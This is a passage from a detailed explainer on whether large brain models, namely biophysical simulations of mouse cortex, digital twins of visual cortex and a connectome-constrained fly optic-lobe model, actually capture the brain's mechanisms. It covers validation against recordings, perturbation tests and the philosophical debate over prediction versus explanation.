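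The simulated cells are electrically simpler than their shapes suggest. Neulite's *Publication*, from the developers of the program that ran the simulation, identifies them as "perisomatic" models. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* says that in these models the main ion channels sit around the cell body and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one. The dendrites mostly pass current along, whereas real apical dendrites can generate large electrical events themselves. The public version of the software also places synapses at random positions within the connection rules and accepts only a constant current as outside input, like I in the worked example.

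The model has 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 per neuron. This is roughly half the number the Allen group estimated in a 2018 study for an excitatory layer 4 cell in V1, although that estimate included inputs from outside the cortex.

With its announcement, the Allen Institute released an animation of neurons flashing in a resting state, but it mentioned no visual stimulus and no comparison of the simulated activity with recordings from mice. Arkhipov told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He described the result as a demonstration of technical feasibility and said that making it realistic would take much more experimental data and modeling. So far, the Fugaku run provides good evidence that computers can simulate a mouse cortex with branching neurons, but very little that the simulated cortex behaves like a real one.

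The gap between computing power and data is even wider for the human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, with wiring derived from magnetic resonance imaging. The smallest block that such a scan resolves contains many thousands of neurons, so rules have to supply all the finer wiring. To save memory, the program can recompute synapses from a rule whenever it needs them instead of storing them. Synapses recomputed this way have no individually measured strengths. Feng and colleagues put the scarcity of detailed data first among the obstacles to simulating a whole brain.

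### Visual cortex, compared with recordings

The Allen Institute's 2020 model of V1 is about forty times smaller than the Fugaku model, but researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions, one with branching neurons and one with point neurons, both fitted to the same cell recordings.

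The most revealing test of the branching version used electrical currents as well as spikes. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues, 2023) compared this version with recordings from mice shown a bright, full-screen flash. The recordings came from Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with electrodes every 20 micrometers, which pick up both the spikes of nearby neurons and slower voltage changes in the surrounding tissue. From the slower signal, Rimehaug and colleagues calculated the depths at which current flowed into cells (a "sink") and out of them (a "source").

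Most of the 44 mice with usable data showed a similar pattern. A sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash. Between 50 and 60 milliseconds, longer-lasting sinks formed in the layers above and below, and the middle of the cortex became a source. One common pattern accounted for half the variance between animals.

Current that enters a neuron at one place has to leave it at another, so an excitatory synapse high on the apical dendrite produces a sink near the surface and a source deeper down. If a modeler moves the synapse close to the cell body, the sink moves down too, but the neuron may fire about as often as before. In the full network, Rimehaug and colleagues likewise found that changing the positions of synapses on the dendrites changed the currents but hardly affected firing rates, while changing the strengths of synapses changed firing rates but hardly affected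 the pattern of currents.

The model could match the recorded firing rates while its currents were wrong, so its currents need testing too. It reproduced both only after Rimehaug and colleagues moved synapses and added feedback from higher visual areas. The feedback mainly affected the later part of the response. If the Fugaku run placed synapses at random, as the public software does, its currents are probably wrong in the same way, even where its firing rates are plausible. A digital twin like the one Wang and colleagues built can't be tested this way because it computes no currents.

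Rimehaug and colleagues adjusted the model until it reproduced the responses to the flash. The match therefore shows that a circuit of this kind can produce both signals, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for a stimulus not used in the fitting. Their measure of similarity between current patterns also compares only the timing and depth of the currents, not their overall size. In *Uncovering population contributions to the extracellular potential in the mouse visual system*, the model receives spikes that experimenters recorded during the flash in the thalamus and in LM, a higher visual area, so the simulated V1 cannot influence the feedback it receives. A random source firing 1,000 times a second represents the rest of the brain.

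The latest version of the V1 model, by Ito and colleagues, has about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. Each neuron is a point without dendrites and has a single voltage, so the model runs faster than real time on one graphics processor. This speed let them replace manual tuning with gradient descent, the method used to train digital twins. They adjusted the strengths of synapses within V1 and of the background input until firing resembled Neuropixels recordings made during a gray screen and during drifting stripes. They then tested the network on 118 natural pictures that they had not used in training.

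To compare the model with mice, they scored how similar the distributions were for each cell type. Rimehaug and colleagues used a score of this kind, equal to one minus the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 30 percent of recorded neurons fire less than once a second and 50 percent of simulated neurons do, the gap at that point is 0.20. If no other gap is larger, the score is 0.80. Ito and colleagues report these median similarity scores, where higher is better:

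| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, gray screen | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Firing rate, drifting stripes | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Selectivity for the angle of the stripes | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Firing rate, natural pictures | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Selectivity among natural pictures | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Training improved the scores for firing rates most. The scores for selectivity, which is more informative about what the neurons compute, improved less and ended lower. The scores for natural pictures are the fairer test because the training used none of those pictures. The low scores before training show that anatomy and cell physiology alone did little to determine the network's activity. With the best available measurements of wiring and synapses, the untrained network was stable, but its neurons fired at the wrong rates.

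A score of 0.65 here is not comparable to the twin's median normalized correlation of 0.65, because it compares distributions, not individual neurons. Swapping the firing rates of two simulated neurons of the same type leaves the distribution score unchanged, whereas swapping two neurons' predictions in a twin would usually greatly lower both neurons' correlations.

The trained model also predicted that one class of excitatory neuron in layer 5, near-projecting cells, would respond less reliably to pictures than the layer's other excitatory neurons. Ito and colleagues had trained all the layer 5 excitatory classes towards the same firing targets, so the difference had to come from the wiring. They then found the same difference in labeled neurons from the mouse that the electron-microscope map came from. In that map, near-projecting cells also receive far fewer synapses.

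They also computed the picture that most strongly excites individual simulated neurons, by fitting a separate deep network to each neuron's responses, in effect making a digital twin of the simulation. For neurons in the upper layers of cortex, many of the pictures closely resembled those found in real mice. The pictures for neurons in deeper layers were more complex, and nobody has yet checked them in an animal.

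Tests like these depend on recordings from the region being modeled, and a large model can look well validated when most of the data come from elsewhere. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* models the parts of touch cortex that do not serve the whiskers. Its reviewers objected that most of its comparisons used responses to whisker movement, with some from visual cortex. They also complained that the paper showed hardly any raw firing rates.

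### What the models leave out

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, of which 10 million are in the cortex, so a model of cortex alone leaves out most of the brain's neurons. The thalamus is the most serious omission because it forms loops with the cortex. Neurons in layer 6 of the cortex send fibers back to the thalamus, so the cortex influences its own input. In the V1 models, the thalamic units are filters or recordings that send spikes to the cortex but receive none.

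The Fugaku model also lacks neuromodulators, as Arkhipov told GeekWire. These are chemicals, such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine, that a few small groups of cells release over large parts of the brain. They change how readily neurons fire, for example between sleep and waking. Modelers can include them if they have the data. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a simulation of over 10,000 neurons that receives noradrenaline inputs and signals from seven thalamic and cortical regions. It predicted how firing rates differ between quiet wakefulness and movement, and how they change when experimenters block noradrenaline receptors or inactivate the thalamus. The Fugaku model has about 900 times as many neurons, and its builders would need such data for every area.

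Arkhipov also named plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections. Ito and colleagues adjusted the strengths of synapses to fit recordings, but those strengths stay fixed while the network runs, so it learns nothing from the pictures it processes. Many real synapses also weaken or strengthen within a fraction of a second when spikes arrive in quick succession, whereas the synapse model in the Neulite software produces the same change in conductance after every spike.

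Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, take up released transmitter and excess potassium from around the neurons and help regulate the blood supply. The 17 cell classes in the 2020 V1 model and the 19 types in its successor are all neurons. Leaving out glia amounts to assuming that the fluid around the neurons stays the same however much they fire.

The whole-cortex model has no detailed sensory input, and neither model has a body. When a mouse moves its eyes or starts to run, it changes what reaches its visual cortex a moment later. In the simulated V1, the neurons' activity has no effect on the film that serves as input.

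## Does predicting a neuron's responses reveal what causes them?

A model can predict a neuron's responses to every possible input and still be wrong about what causes them. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that a neuron's activity r follows its input s with a lag, and that the neuron also excites itself through a loop with a neighbor:

τ dr/dt = −r + s + w × r

Here τ is the neuron's own lag and w is the strength of the loop. With τ = 10 milliseconds and w = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes −0.5r + s. Doubling both sides then gives

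20 dr/dt = −r + 2s

This equation also describes a neuron with no loop, a lag of 20 milliseconds and an input connection twice as strong. If the two neurons start with the same activity, their activity stays equal for any input they share, so no one can tell them apart by recording s and r, however precisely.

Cutting the loop distinguishes the two circuits. With the loop intact and a steady input of 5, both neurons settle at an activity of 10. After the cut, the looped neuron settles at 5, while the other, which has no loop, stays at 10. An experimenter could also rule out one of the circuits by measuring the neuron's own lag separately, for example by injecting current into a slice of tissue. The responses alone don't show whether the neuron has a loop, and some theories of consciousness depend on whether such loops exist.

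### Equal predictions from different networks

The same ambiguity appears in real digital twins. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. All eight had the same recurrent stage, the same kind of readout and the same training objective. They differed only in the first stage, which extracts features from each video frame.

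After training, Lima and colleagues froze the networks and tested what a simple classifier could learn from their hidden layers. In the orientation test, the classifier had to sort striped patterns into eight ranges of angle, using the 108 numbers that the first stage produces for a picture. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125. In two other tests, the classifier had to detect a faint target or tell which way a field of dots was moving, and guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for four of the eight networks:

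| First stage | Prediction of neurons | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |

The small convolutional network and SqueezeNet predicted neurons' responses almost equally well, but the classifier read orientation far better from the small network, by a margin larger than the variation between repeated training runs. RegNet and AlexNet also had similar prediction scores, but the classifier read orientation better from RegNet, and contrast and motion better from AlexNet. A physiologist who studied one twin's hidden layers to learn how V1 represents the angle of an edge would get an answer that depended partly on the choice of network.

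Prediction accuracy does carry some information about the hidden layers. Among the eight networks, orientation could generally be read more accurately from the hidden layers of those that predicted neurons better (correlation 0.79). Their hidden activity also tended to be spread over more independent dimensions, as it is in real V1, though no network had as many as V1. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that eight networks of one family are a small sample, but the trend suggests that better prediction narrows the range of possible representations without reducing it to one.

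Two limits of the experiment may exaggerate the disagreement between the networks. First, a simple classifier finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, so SqueezeNet may contain just as much information about orientation in a form that is harder to extract. Second, the two best twins, with raw correlations of about 0.53, still made many errors, and perhaps not the same ones. Some of the differences between them might disappear with better data, but others could remain, because the two neurons in the opening example differ even though their predictions are identical.

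It is also hard to infer the number of processing stages from prediction scores. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with only four convolutional layers predicted mouse visual cortex as well as, or better than, networks with many more, including one with about a hundred. They connect this with the mouse's visual system having fewer stages than a primate's. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on already knowing the anatomy.

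Models that predict a neuron's responses equally well can also differ greatly in size. In *Nature* in 2026, Cowley and colleagues compressed a large network that predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V4 into models that had about 5,000 times fewer parameters and predicted about as well. Most of the large network's parameters were therefore unnecessary for the predictions, and its accuracy didn't show that V4 needs anything similar. The result also gives some support to the hope of learning mechanisms from such models, because a small network is much easier to analyze. Cowley and colleagues used one to work out how a neuron that responds to dots might detect them. Experimenters can test this specific hypothesis in V4, but the compression itself doesn't show that V4 works that way.

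Researchers can't check any of these inferences against a known answer, because nobody knows the correct model of visual cortex. In 2023, Han, Poggio and Cheung instead tested the usual comparison methods on an artificial network whose design they knew. They treated its units as recorded neurons and checked whether the methods would pick out the right design from a set of candidates. The methods succeeded only in some cases. The results depended heavily on factors unrelated to the design, such as the choice of pictures, and the scores were a poor guide to broad features of the architecture. A brain is a harder case, because the candidates in this test included the right design, whereas the networks that neuroscientists compare with cortex probably don't.

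### Anatomy in the readout weights

The best evidence that a twin captures something about the circuit comes from the mouse whose tissue was mapped with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues trained their twin without anatomical data, then used a simple statistical classifier to predict facts about each neuron from its 512 readout weights.

When the classifier predicted which of four visual areas a neuron came from, its balanced accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of correct answers within each category, averaged over the categories, so a classifier can't score well by always naming the largest one. For 11 types of excitatory neuron, defined by their shape and connections in the electron-microscope images, the balanced accuracy was 32 percent, compared with 9 percent for guessing.

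The readout weights might predict cell type only because they reveal each neuron's depth in the cortex. The cell types lie at different depths, and the microscope's signal is noisier at some depths than at others. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues compared a classifier given only each neuron's depth with one given both depth and the weights. Adding the weights significantly improved the predictions, so they contain information about cell type that depth doesn't provide. The comparison doesn't show how much they add.

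Predictions about dendrites may be similarly indirect. Weis and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, analyzed the shapes of more than 30,000 neurons from the same tissue. In layer 4, apical dendrites were on average 16 percent shorter in V1 than in the neighboring areas, and neurons that lacked the usual tuft of branches at the top were mostly in V1. Because a neuron's weights reveal its area, they can help predict the shape of its dendrites even if they contain no information about how dendrites vary within an area. Some of the twin's ability to predict details of dendritic shape may therefore come from information about the cell's location.

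The connections between neurons provide a more demanding test. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, studied 148 neurons whose output fibers people had checked and extended by hand, along with 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. For each of the 148, they compared the cells it connected to with unconnected cells that had a dendrite within 5 micrometers of its output fiber, so proximity alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

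The twin let the researchers separate what a neuron responds to (its readout weights) from where in the visual field it responds (its readout position). Neurons with similar weights were more likely to form synapses with each other than with nearby cells that had different weights. This was true within areas, for feedforward connections, and for feedback connections from later areas to V1. Similar readout positions did not make a synapse more likely once an axon and a dendrite had come close together. Responses to films also correlated weakly with the size of synapses, a rough guide to their strength. The correlation was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variance.

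In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Zhiwei Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used the same twin to look for changes to a picture that don't affect a neuron's response. They connected the neurons' preferences to synaptic wiring in the upper layers of V1. To check the method, they recorded from three more mice and found that the pictures derived through a twin were very similar to those derived from the animals' own responses.

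These studies show that a twin can help researchers discover facts about a circuit, but not that the twin contains the circuit. Ding and colleagues repeated their main analyses using responses measured in the mouse instead of the twin's predictions, and again found that similar neurons tend to connect. The information about wiring was therefore already in the neurons' responses, and any accurate summary of those responses would carry some of it.

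The twin was still useful. It could predict responses to 250 film clips, when the experimenters had recorded the animal's responses to only six repeated clips, and the similarities it computed predicted connections better than those computed from the recordings. But two neurons with similar readout weights are not connected to each other in the twin. Ding and colleagues write that they "treat this model as a black box" and advise care in interpreting its internal representations.

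### Realistic activity from the wrong values

Biophysical simulations face the same problem. The classic demonstration comes from the pyloric network, a circuit much smaller than the cortex. Its neurons produce a regular rhythm that moves food through part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built a three-cell model of the network and simulated more than 20 million versions, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synaptic strengths.

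About 2 percent of the versions, or more than 400,000, produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals. Some of them had almost indistinguishable activity but very different underlying values. A synapse that was strong in one version might be weak in another, with other properties compensating. Because many sets of values give the right rhythm, a modeler can't tell from the rhythm which set a particular animal has. Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals may differ from one another in the same way, in which case no single set would be correct for all of them.

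A model of the cortex has far more adjustable values than a model of three cells, and comparisons with recordings constrain only some of them. In the V1 models described earlier, firing rates revealed little about where the synapses were, and many other combinations of synaptic strengths might have matched the activity that Ito and colleagues trained their model to reproduce. When Arkhipov and colleagues drastically simplified their simulated layer 4, it still performed satisfactorily on many measurements, although its quantitative agreement with experiments got worse. Good results on those measurements are therefore poor evidence for the biological detail in the full version.

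Still, the two kinds of model can be wrong in different ways. All of Prinz and colleagues' versions had three neurons, with channels and synapses that corresponded to real ones, but they differed in how strong these were. A researcher can sometimes measure those strengths and discard the versions with the wrong values. If a twin has the wrong internal steps, there is usually nothing to measure, because its features do not stand for particular cells or synapses. If a theory requires a certain type of connection, a simulation with slightly wrong connection strengths may still qualify, whereas a twin may lack the connection altogether.

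### What silencing a neuron can reveal

Perturbation tests address this ambiguity. An experimenter changes something inside the brain, makes the corresponding change in the model, and compares the effects. In the opening example, both neurons responded identically until the loop was cut. Two models can make identical predictions about a circuit running normally but different predictions about what happens when one of its parts stops working.

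Researchers usually do this with optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light can excite or silence them for a fraction of a second. They can silence one cell type without silencing its neighbors, or switch off a feedback pathway while the animal keeps watching the screen. To test a biophysical simulation, a modeler can hold the corresponding cells below their firing threshold or set the corresponding synapses' strength to zero. If the model reproduced the right activity through the wrong mechanism, its remaining cells will often respond differently from those in the animal.

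The same experiment is difficult to run on Wang and colleagues' twin, which has no inhibitory neurons to switch off. Setting one neuron's predicted activity to zero changes no other prediction. Removing a shared feature would change the predictions for many neurons at once, but that feature doesn't correspond to anything an experimenter could silence in the cortex.

OmniMouse, the larger twin described earlier, can use the activity of some neurons to predict others, but this does not solve the problem because it learned from recordings in which nobody intervened. If neurons A and B both copy a third neuron, C, which fires on half of all frames, then B is silent in the recordings whenever A is. A network trained on them will predict that B is silent whenever it receives a zero for A. But if an experimenter silences A with light, C continues as before and B still fires on half the frames. The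 network's prediction, though correct for the recordings, is wrong about the effect of silencing A.

A twin trained on experiments in which researchers silenced neurons could learn to predict the effects of those interventions. A fair test would use interventions absent from the training data, just as a fair test of ordinary predictions uses new films. Even if the twin passed, the test would cover only the parts that experimenters could manipulate.

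In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen, Gerstner and Bellec fitted recurrent networks to recordings and tested whether they could predict the results of optogenetic experiments left out of the fitting. Standard networks did poorly. Adding some biological structure, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons that communicate by spikes, improved the predictions for both artificial data and recordings from mice. This is good evidence that a model that closely fits normal activity won't necessarily respond correctly to an intervention, and that including some biological structure can help.

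Few such tests have been done on the models in this field. Arkhipov and colleagues reported that their simulated layer 4 reproduced the effects of some optogenetic perturbations. The simulation of motor cortex described earlier also predicted the effects of some interventions. These results are stronger evidence than a match with ordinary activity, but they cover only a few interventions and provide little evidence about the rest of the circuit. None of the checks on visual-cortex twins described earlier was a test of this kind.

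Researchers can also learn a lot by perturbing only the model. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a language model that predicted activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, even though it had learned only from written text. Toneva's group suspected that word length explained this, because words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. When they located and disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex.

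The experiment explained why the model's predictions had succeeded and showed that the success didn't come from processing sound as the auditory cortex does. Toneva adds that her group noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar part of the brain, a similar correlation could easily go undetected. But her group changed only the model, so to find out what the auditory cortex itself uses, someone would have to intervene in the cortex as well, or design speech in which the number of letters and the number of sounds aren't correlated.

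### The dispute over explanation

Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether a model that predicts the brain also explains it. In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains a phenomenon in neuroscience only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. A model that fails this strict requirement may summarize the data very accurately, but in their view it does not explain them.

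By this standard, a digital twin of visual cortex gets only its last step partly right, because the features that produce its outputs don't correspond to any known parts of the brain. A biophysical simulation is designed to meet the standard, but it succeeds only if its parts affect one another as they do in the brain. Labeling a variable "synapse" doesn't establish that, which is why Prinz and colleagues' result matters here.

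The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defend neural networks against this criticism. They accept that an explanatory model must map onto a mechanism, but argue that the mapping can be more abstract than critics assume. No two brains match neuron for neuron, yet neuroscientists say that two animals have the same visual areas doing the same work. Cao and Yamins propose that a model need only match a brain in the way that one brain matches another, at a level of description detailed enough for the model to run.

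Cao and Yamins also argue that difficult tasks can be solved in only a few ways. If a network and a brain both have to recognize objects under varied conditions, the demands of the task may lead them to similar solutions. The task would then help to explain why the brain is organized as it is. This argument applies better to networks trained on visual tasks than to Wang and colleagues' twin, which was trained to predict calcium signals, something a mouse's visual cortex didn't evolve to do. The twin might still arrive at similar solutions because it has to reproduce the results of the mouse's visual processing, but this requires a separate argument.

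In a recent study, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested vision networks with 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, the networks predicted the recorded neurons' responses fairly well. When the researchers reversed the test, many of the networks' internal features were hard to predict from the neurons. This imbalance did not appear when they used one brain's neurons to predict another's.

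These networks fall short if a model should match a brain as well as another brain does. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026), covering the same study, reports that the researchers think neuroscientists need tools to identify which features of a model correspond to real neural activity. Limited sampling can explain only part of the imbalance. Researchers record a small share of neurons, so features that seem absent from the brain might appear in cells they missed, but recordings from a second brain are also a small sample, and the two brains' recordings predicted each other. The features that did align with the brain were also better at predicting human behavior, so parts of a network may satisfy Cao and Yamins's standard even if the whole doesn't. The study tested networks built for vision, and a twin trained on neural recordings might do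 better or worse.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, see promise in large models of brain activity but argue that accurate prediction does not by itself provide scientific understanding. Researchers still have to link what the model computes to the mechanisms behind neural activity. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Pavlick said, "You can't explain one black box with another black box." This is a fair objection to stopping once a twin predicts well, but it is less persuasive against using the twin to find out more, since researchers can measure and alter every part of a network, which they can't do with a brain. Cowley and colleagues' small models and Toneva's word-length experiment are examples of researchers examining a model's inner workings.

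The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the shape of a spike and also explained it by the flow of sodium and potassium. Hodgkin and Huxley had separated the two currents in experiments, which supported that explanation. But they warned in 1952 that the accuracy of the equations was no evidence for the particular mechanism they had imagined for the changes in the membrane. The model predicted those changes without explaining them, and how the membrane let the ions through remained a guess until other researchers studied the channels themselves.

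*Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, suggests that these models could help doctors choose which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state, even if nobody understands the relationships the models have learned. The models would need to pass perturbation tests, because this use depends on predicting the effects of stimulation. The essay also suggests that people probably could never grasp explanations spread over so many parameters. It compares a sufficiently complete model to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it describes and therefore useless.

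Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this issue in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The question about the body applies to both digital twins and biophysical simulations, since neither Wang and colleagues' twin nor the V1 simulations can explain how an animal's movements shape what it sees.

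These arguments are mostly about what people can learn from a model. Judging a model against a theory of consciousness instead requires knowing which parts the model has and how they affect one another. A complete biophysical simulation could contain every loop that such a theory requires and still be as hard to understand as the brain itself. A small, clear network could help a researcher understand how a V4 neuron detects dots, even if it contains none of the cells or connections that do this in the monkey.

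## Can one model match both the recordings and the wiring?

Digital twins and biophysical simulations are the two ends of a range. For each part of a model, a modeler can use values measured in tissue or let a training program find them, and many models mix the two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) points out that Wang and colleagues' twin is based on cortical activity, not on explicit information about connectivity. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of V1 is near the biophysical end, because its builders took the cells, wiring rules and initial synaptic strengths from experiments.

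A training program also needs a goal, which can be to reproduce recordings, as in a digital twin, or to perform a task, such as detecting which way an edge is moving. If modelers train only on a task, they can use the recordings afterwards as an independent test.

### Visual tasks for a simulated V1

In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) trained the point-neuron version of the Allen V1 model on five visual tasks. They kept its 51,978 neurons, 111 varieties of cell and all its connections. They used gradient descent to adjust only the strengths of synapses, including those from the thalamic filters, and did not let any synapse switch between excitatory and inhibitory.

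The tasks were to judge whether stripes tilted slightly more or less than 45 degrees, to recognize handwritten digits, to notice when a photograph differed from the one before it, to do the same with striped patterns, and to decide whether more of seven cues had appeared on the left or the right. For each possible answer, Chen and colleagues chose 30 excitatory neurons in layer 5, where many cells send signals out of the cortex. The network's answer was the one whose group fired most. Average accuracy was close to the chance level of 42 percent with the original synaptic strengths and 94 percent after training.

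They used small groups of neurons because a more powerful readout would have hidden what the network contributed. When they instead trained a weighted sum of the activity of all 51,978 neurons, the original network reached 87 percent accuracy without any change to its synapses. A large network of varied neurons responds to a picture in so many ways that a good readout can extract most answers from it, so high accuracy on a task is weak evidence about the network unless the readout is simple.

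When Chen and colleagues replaced the layered, mostly local connections with the same number of random ones, the network learned much more slowly and never became as accurate. Replacing the 111 varieties of cell with two generic ones did less harm. The measured synaptic strengths mattered least, since a network that started from random strengths learned slowly at first but ended up equally accurate. Training also moved the strengths far from the original estimates, and the median strength of inhibitory synapses rose 160-fold, from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamperes.

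The trained model resembles mouse V1 in several overall statistics, such as the distribution of firing rates and the number of independent dimensions over which the activity spreads. Some of this resemblance predates training. As with the other V1 simulations, nobody can check the model cell by cell against a mouse.

### A fly's visual system with its measured connections

A closer comparison requires a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the connectome of the fruit fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain that processes signals from the eye. The optic lobe consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they could assemble a map from a few reconstructed columns and repeat it across the visual field.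 The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

Each neuron is a single leaky compartment like the one described earlier. It doesn't fire spikes, because many of these fly neurons don't either. The strength of a connection is

strength = number of synapses × scale factor

The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and other data show whether each connection excites or inhibits. Training fits a scale factor, shared by all connections between the same two cell types, and each type's time constant and resting voltage. The whole network therefore has only 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

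Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate motion in film clips. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate of speed and direction. It received the activity one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The simulated fly neurons had to compare earlier and later frames.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model without any recordings from flies, then compared its predictions with measurements from 26 published studies. Some cells in the optic lobe respond more strongly to increases in brightness and others to decreases. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the ten best versions of the model was right for all 32. The model also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 respond to particular directions of motion, while the cells that send them input do not. It made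 some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response of one cell type, Tm4, to a brief flash at a single point.

To find out what made these predictions possible, the researchers removed parts of the biological information. A network with the correct wiring but random values for everything else still predicted the brightness preferences well, so training contributed little to the score of 32 out of 32. It predicted direction preferences poorly. Networks trained on the task with only a table of which cell types connect also did badly. A cell's preferred direction of motion depends on the detailed wiring and on values that training on the task helped to find.

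This is the best example so far of a model that uses a brain's measured connections and also matches its recorded responses. But the fly's optic lobe is an unusually favorable case, because its columns repeat, most of its neurons are small enough to model as a single compartment, and researchers already knew that the circuit computes motion. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

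### How many neurons must someone record?

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network with the same connectome and the same task, but got different results. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. They did so in one group of versions, but preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group performed only slightly better. In the versions where T4c cells preferred downward motion, two types of cell that inhibit them had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

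The same wiring can thus produce opposite responses, just as digital twins with similar predictions can have different hidden layers. In the fly model, one measurement removed much of the ambiguity. If a researcher keeps only the versions in which T4c prefers upward motion, the two inhibitory types also have the correct preferences.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem. They trained one artificial network, the student, to reproduce the activity of another, the teacher, which represented the brain. Both had the same connections, but their neurons and synapses had different properties. According to *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the connectome was often not enough to determine how a network performing a given task would behave. A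 summary of a talk about the theory on the seminar site World Wide adds that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

A simple circuit illustrates how a few recordings can be enough. Suppose an input s reaches an output neuron through two others, A and B. A's activity is a × s, B's is b × s, and the output neuron adds them to give (a + b) × s. The wiring is known, but a and b are not. If the task requires an output of 3s, a = 1 and b = 2 will work, but so will a = 2.5 and b = 0.5. Recording A is enough to determine both values. If A's activity equals s, then a is 1 and b must be 2.

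If each of 100 intermediate neurons has its own unknown factor, an experimenter would have to record 99 of them. But if the 100 neurons belong to four types, and all neurons of a type share a factor, recording one neuron from each of three types is enough. The number of recordings needed in this circuit depends on the number of independent unknowns. Sharing values within cell types helped the fly model for the same reason.

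Better anatomical data can also reduce the ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognized handwritten digits. When each neuron had only 10 percent of the possible connections, a model given the connections but not their strengths predicted the neurons' activity with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38 because many more strengths were unknown. The correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density when the model was also given rough measurements of the strengths.

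Conclusions about how the fly circuit works may depend on which trained version of the model a researcher examines. *FlyHack* (2026) investigates this by varying the version, the intervention and the comparison model. It warns that comparing the fly model with other kinds of network can't isolate the effect of the wiring, because the networks also differ in recurrence, time constants and training.

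### Learned connections between recorded cells

Modelers can also fit a network's connections to recordings. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* uses networks in which each model neuron represents one recorded cell, as in a twin, but the model neurons also affect one another.

The connections a model learns may differ from those in the animal. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* describes inferring connections from activity as often underconstrained, meaning that many different circuits can fit the same data. If an unrecorded cell drives two recorded ones, training may add a connection between those two that doesn't exist in the brain.

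### A circuit that revealed something in old data

Pathak, Brincat and colleagues (2025), in *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code*, built their model from small circuits of a few neurons each, based on patterns of connection found in real brains. They did not use a connectome or recordings to fit it. In the cortical part, for example, excitatory neurons compete through inhibitory neurons, and the most active ones silence the rest. The model also includes a brainstem, a striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions) and a group of cells that release acetylcholine.

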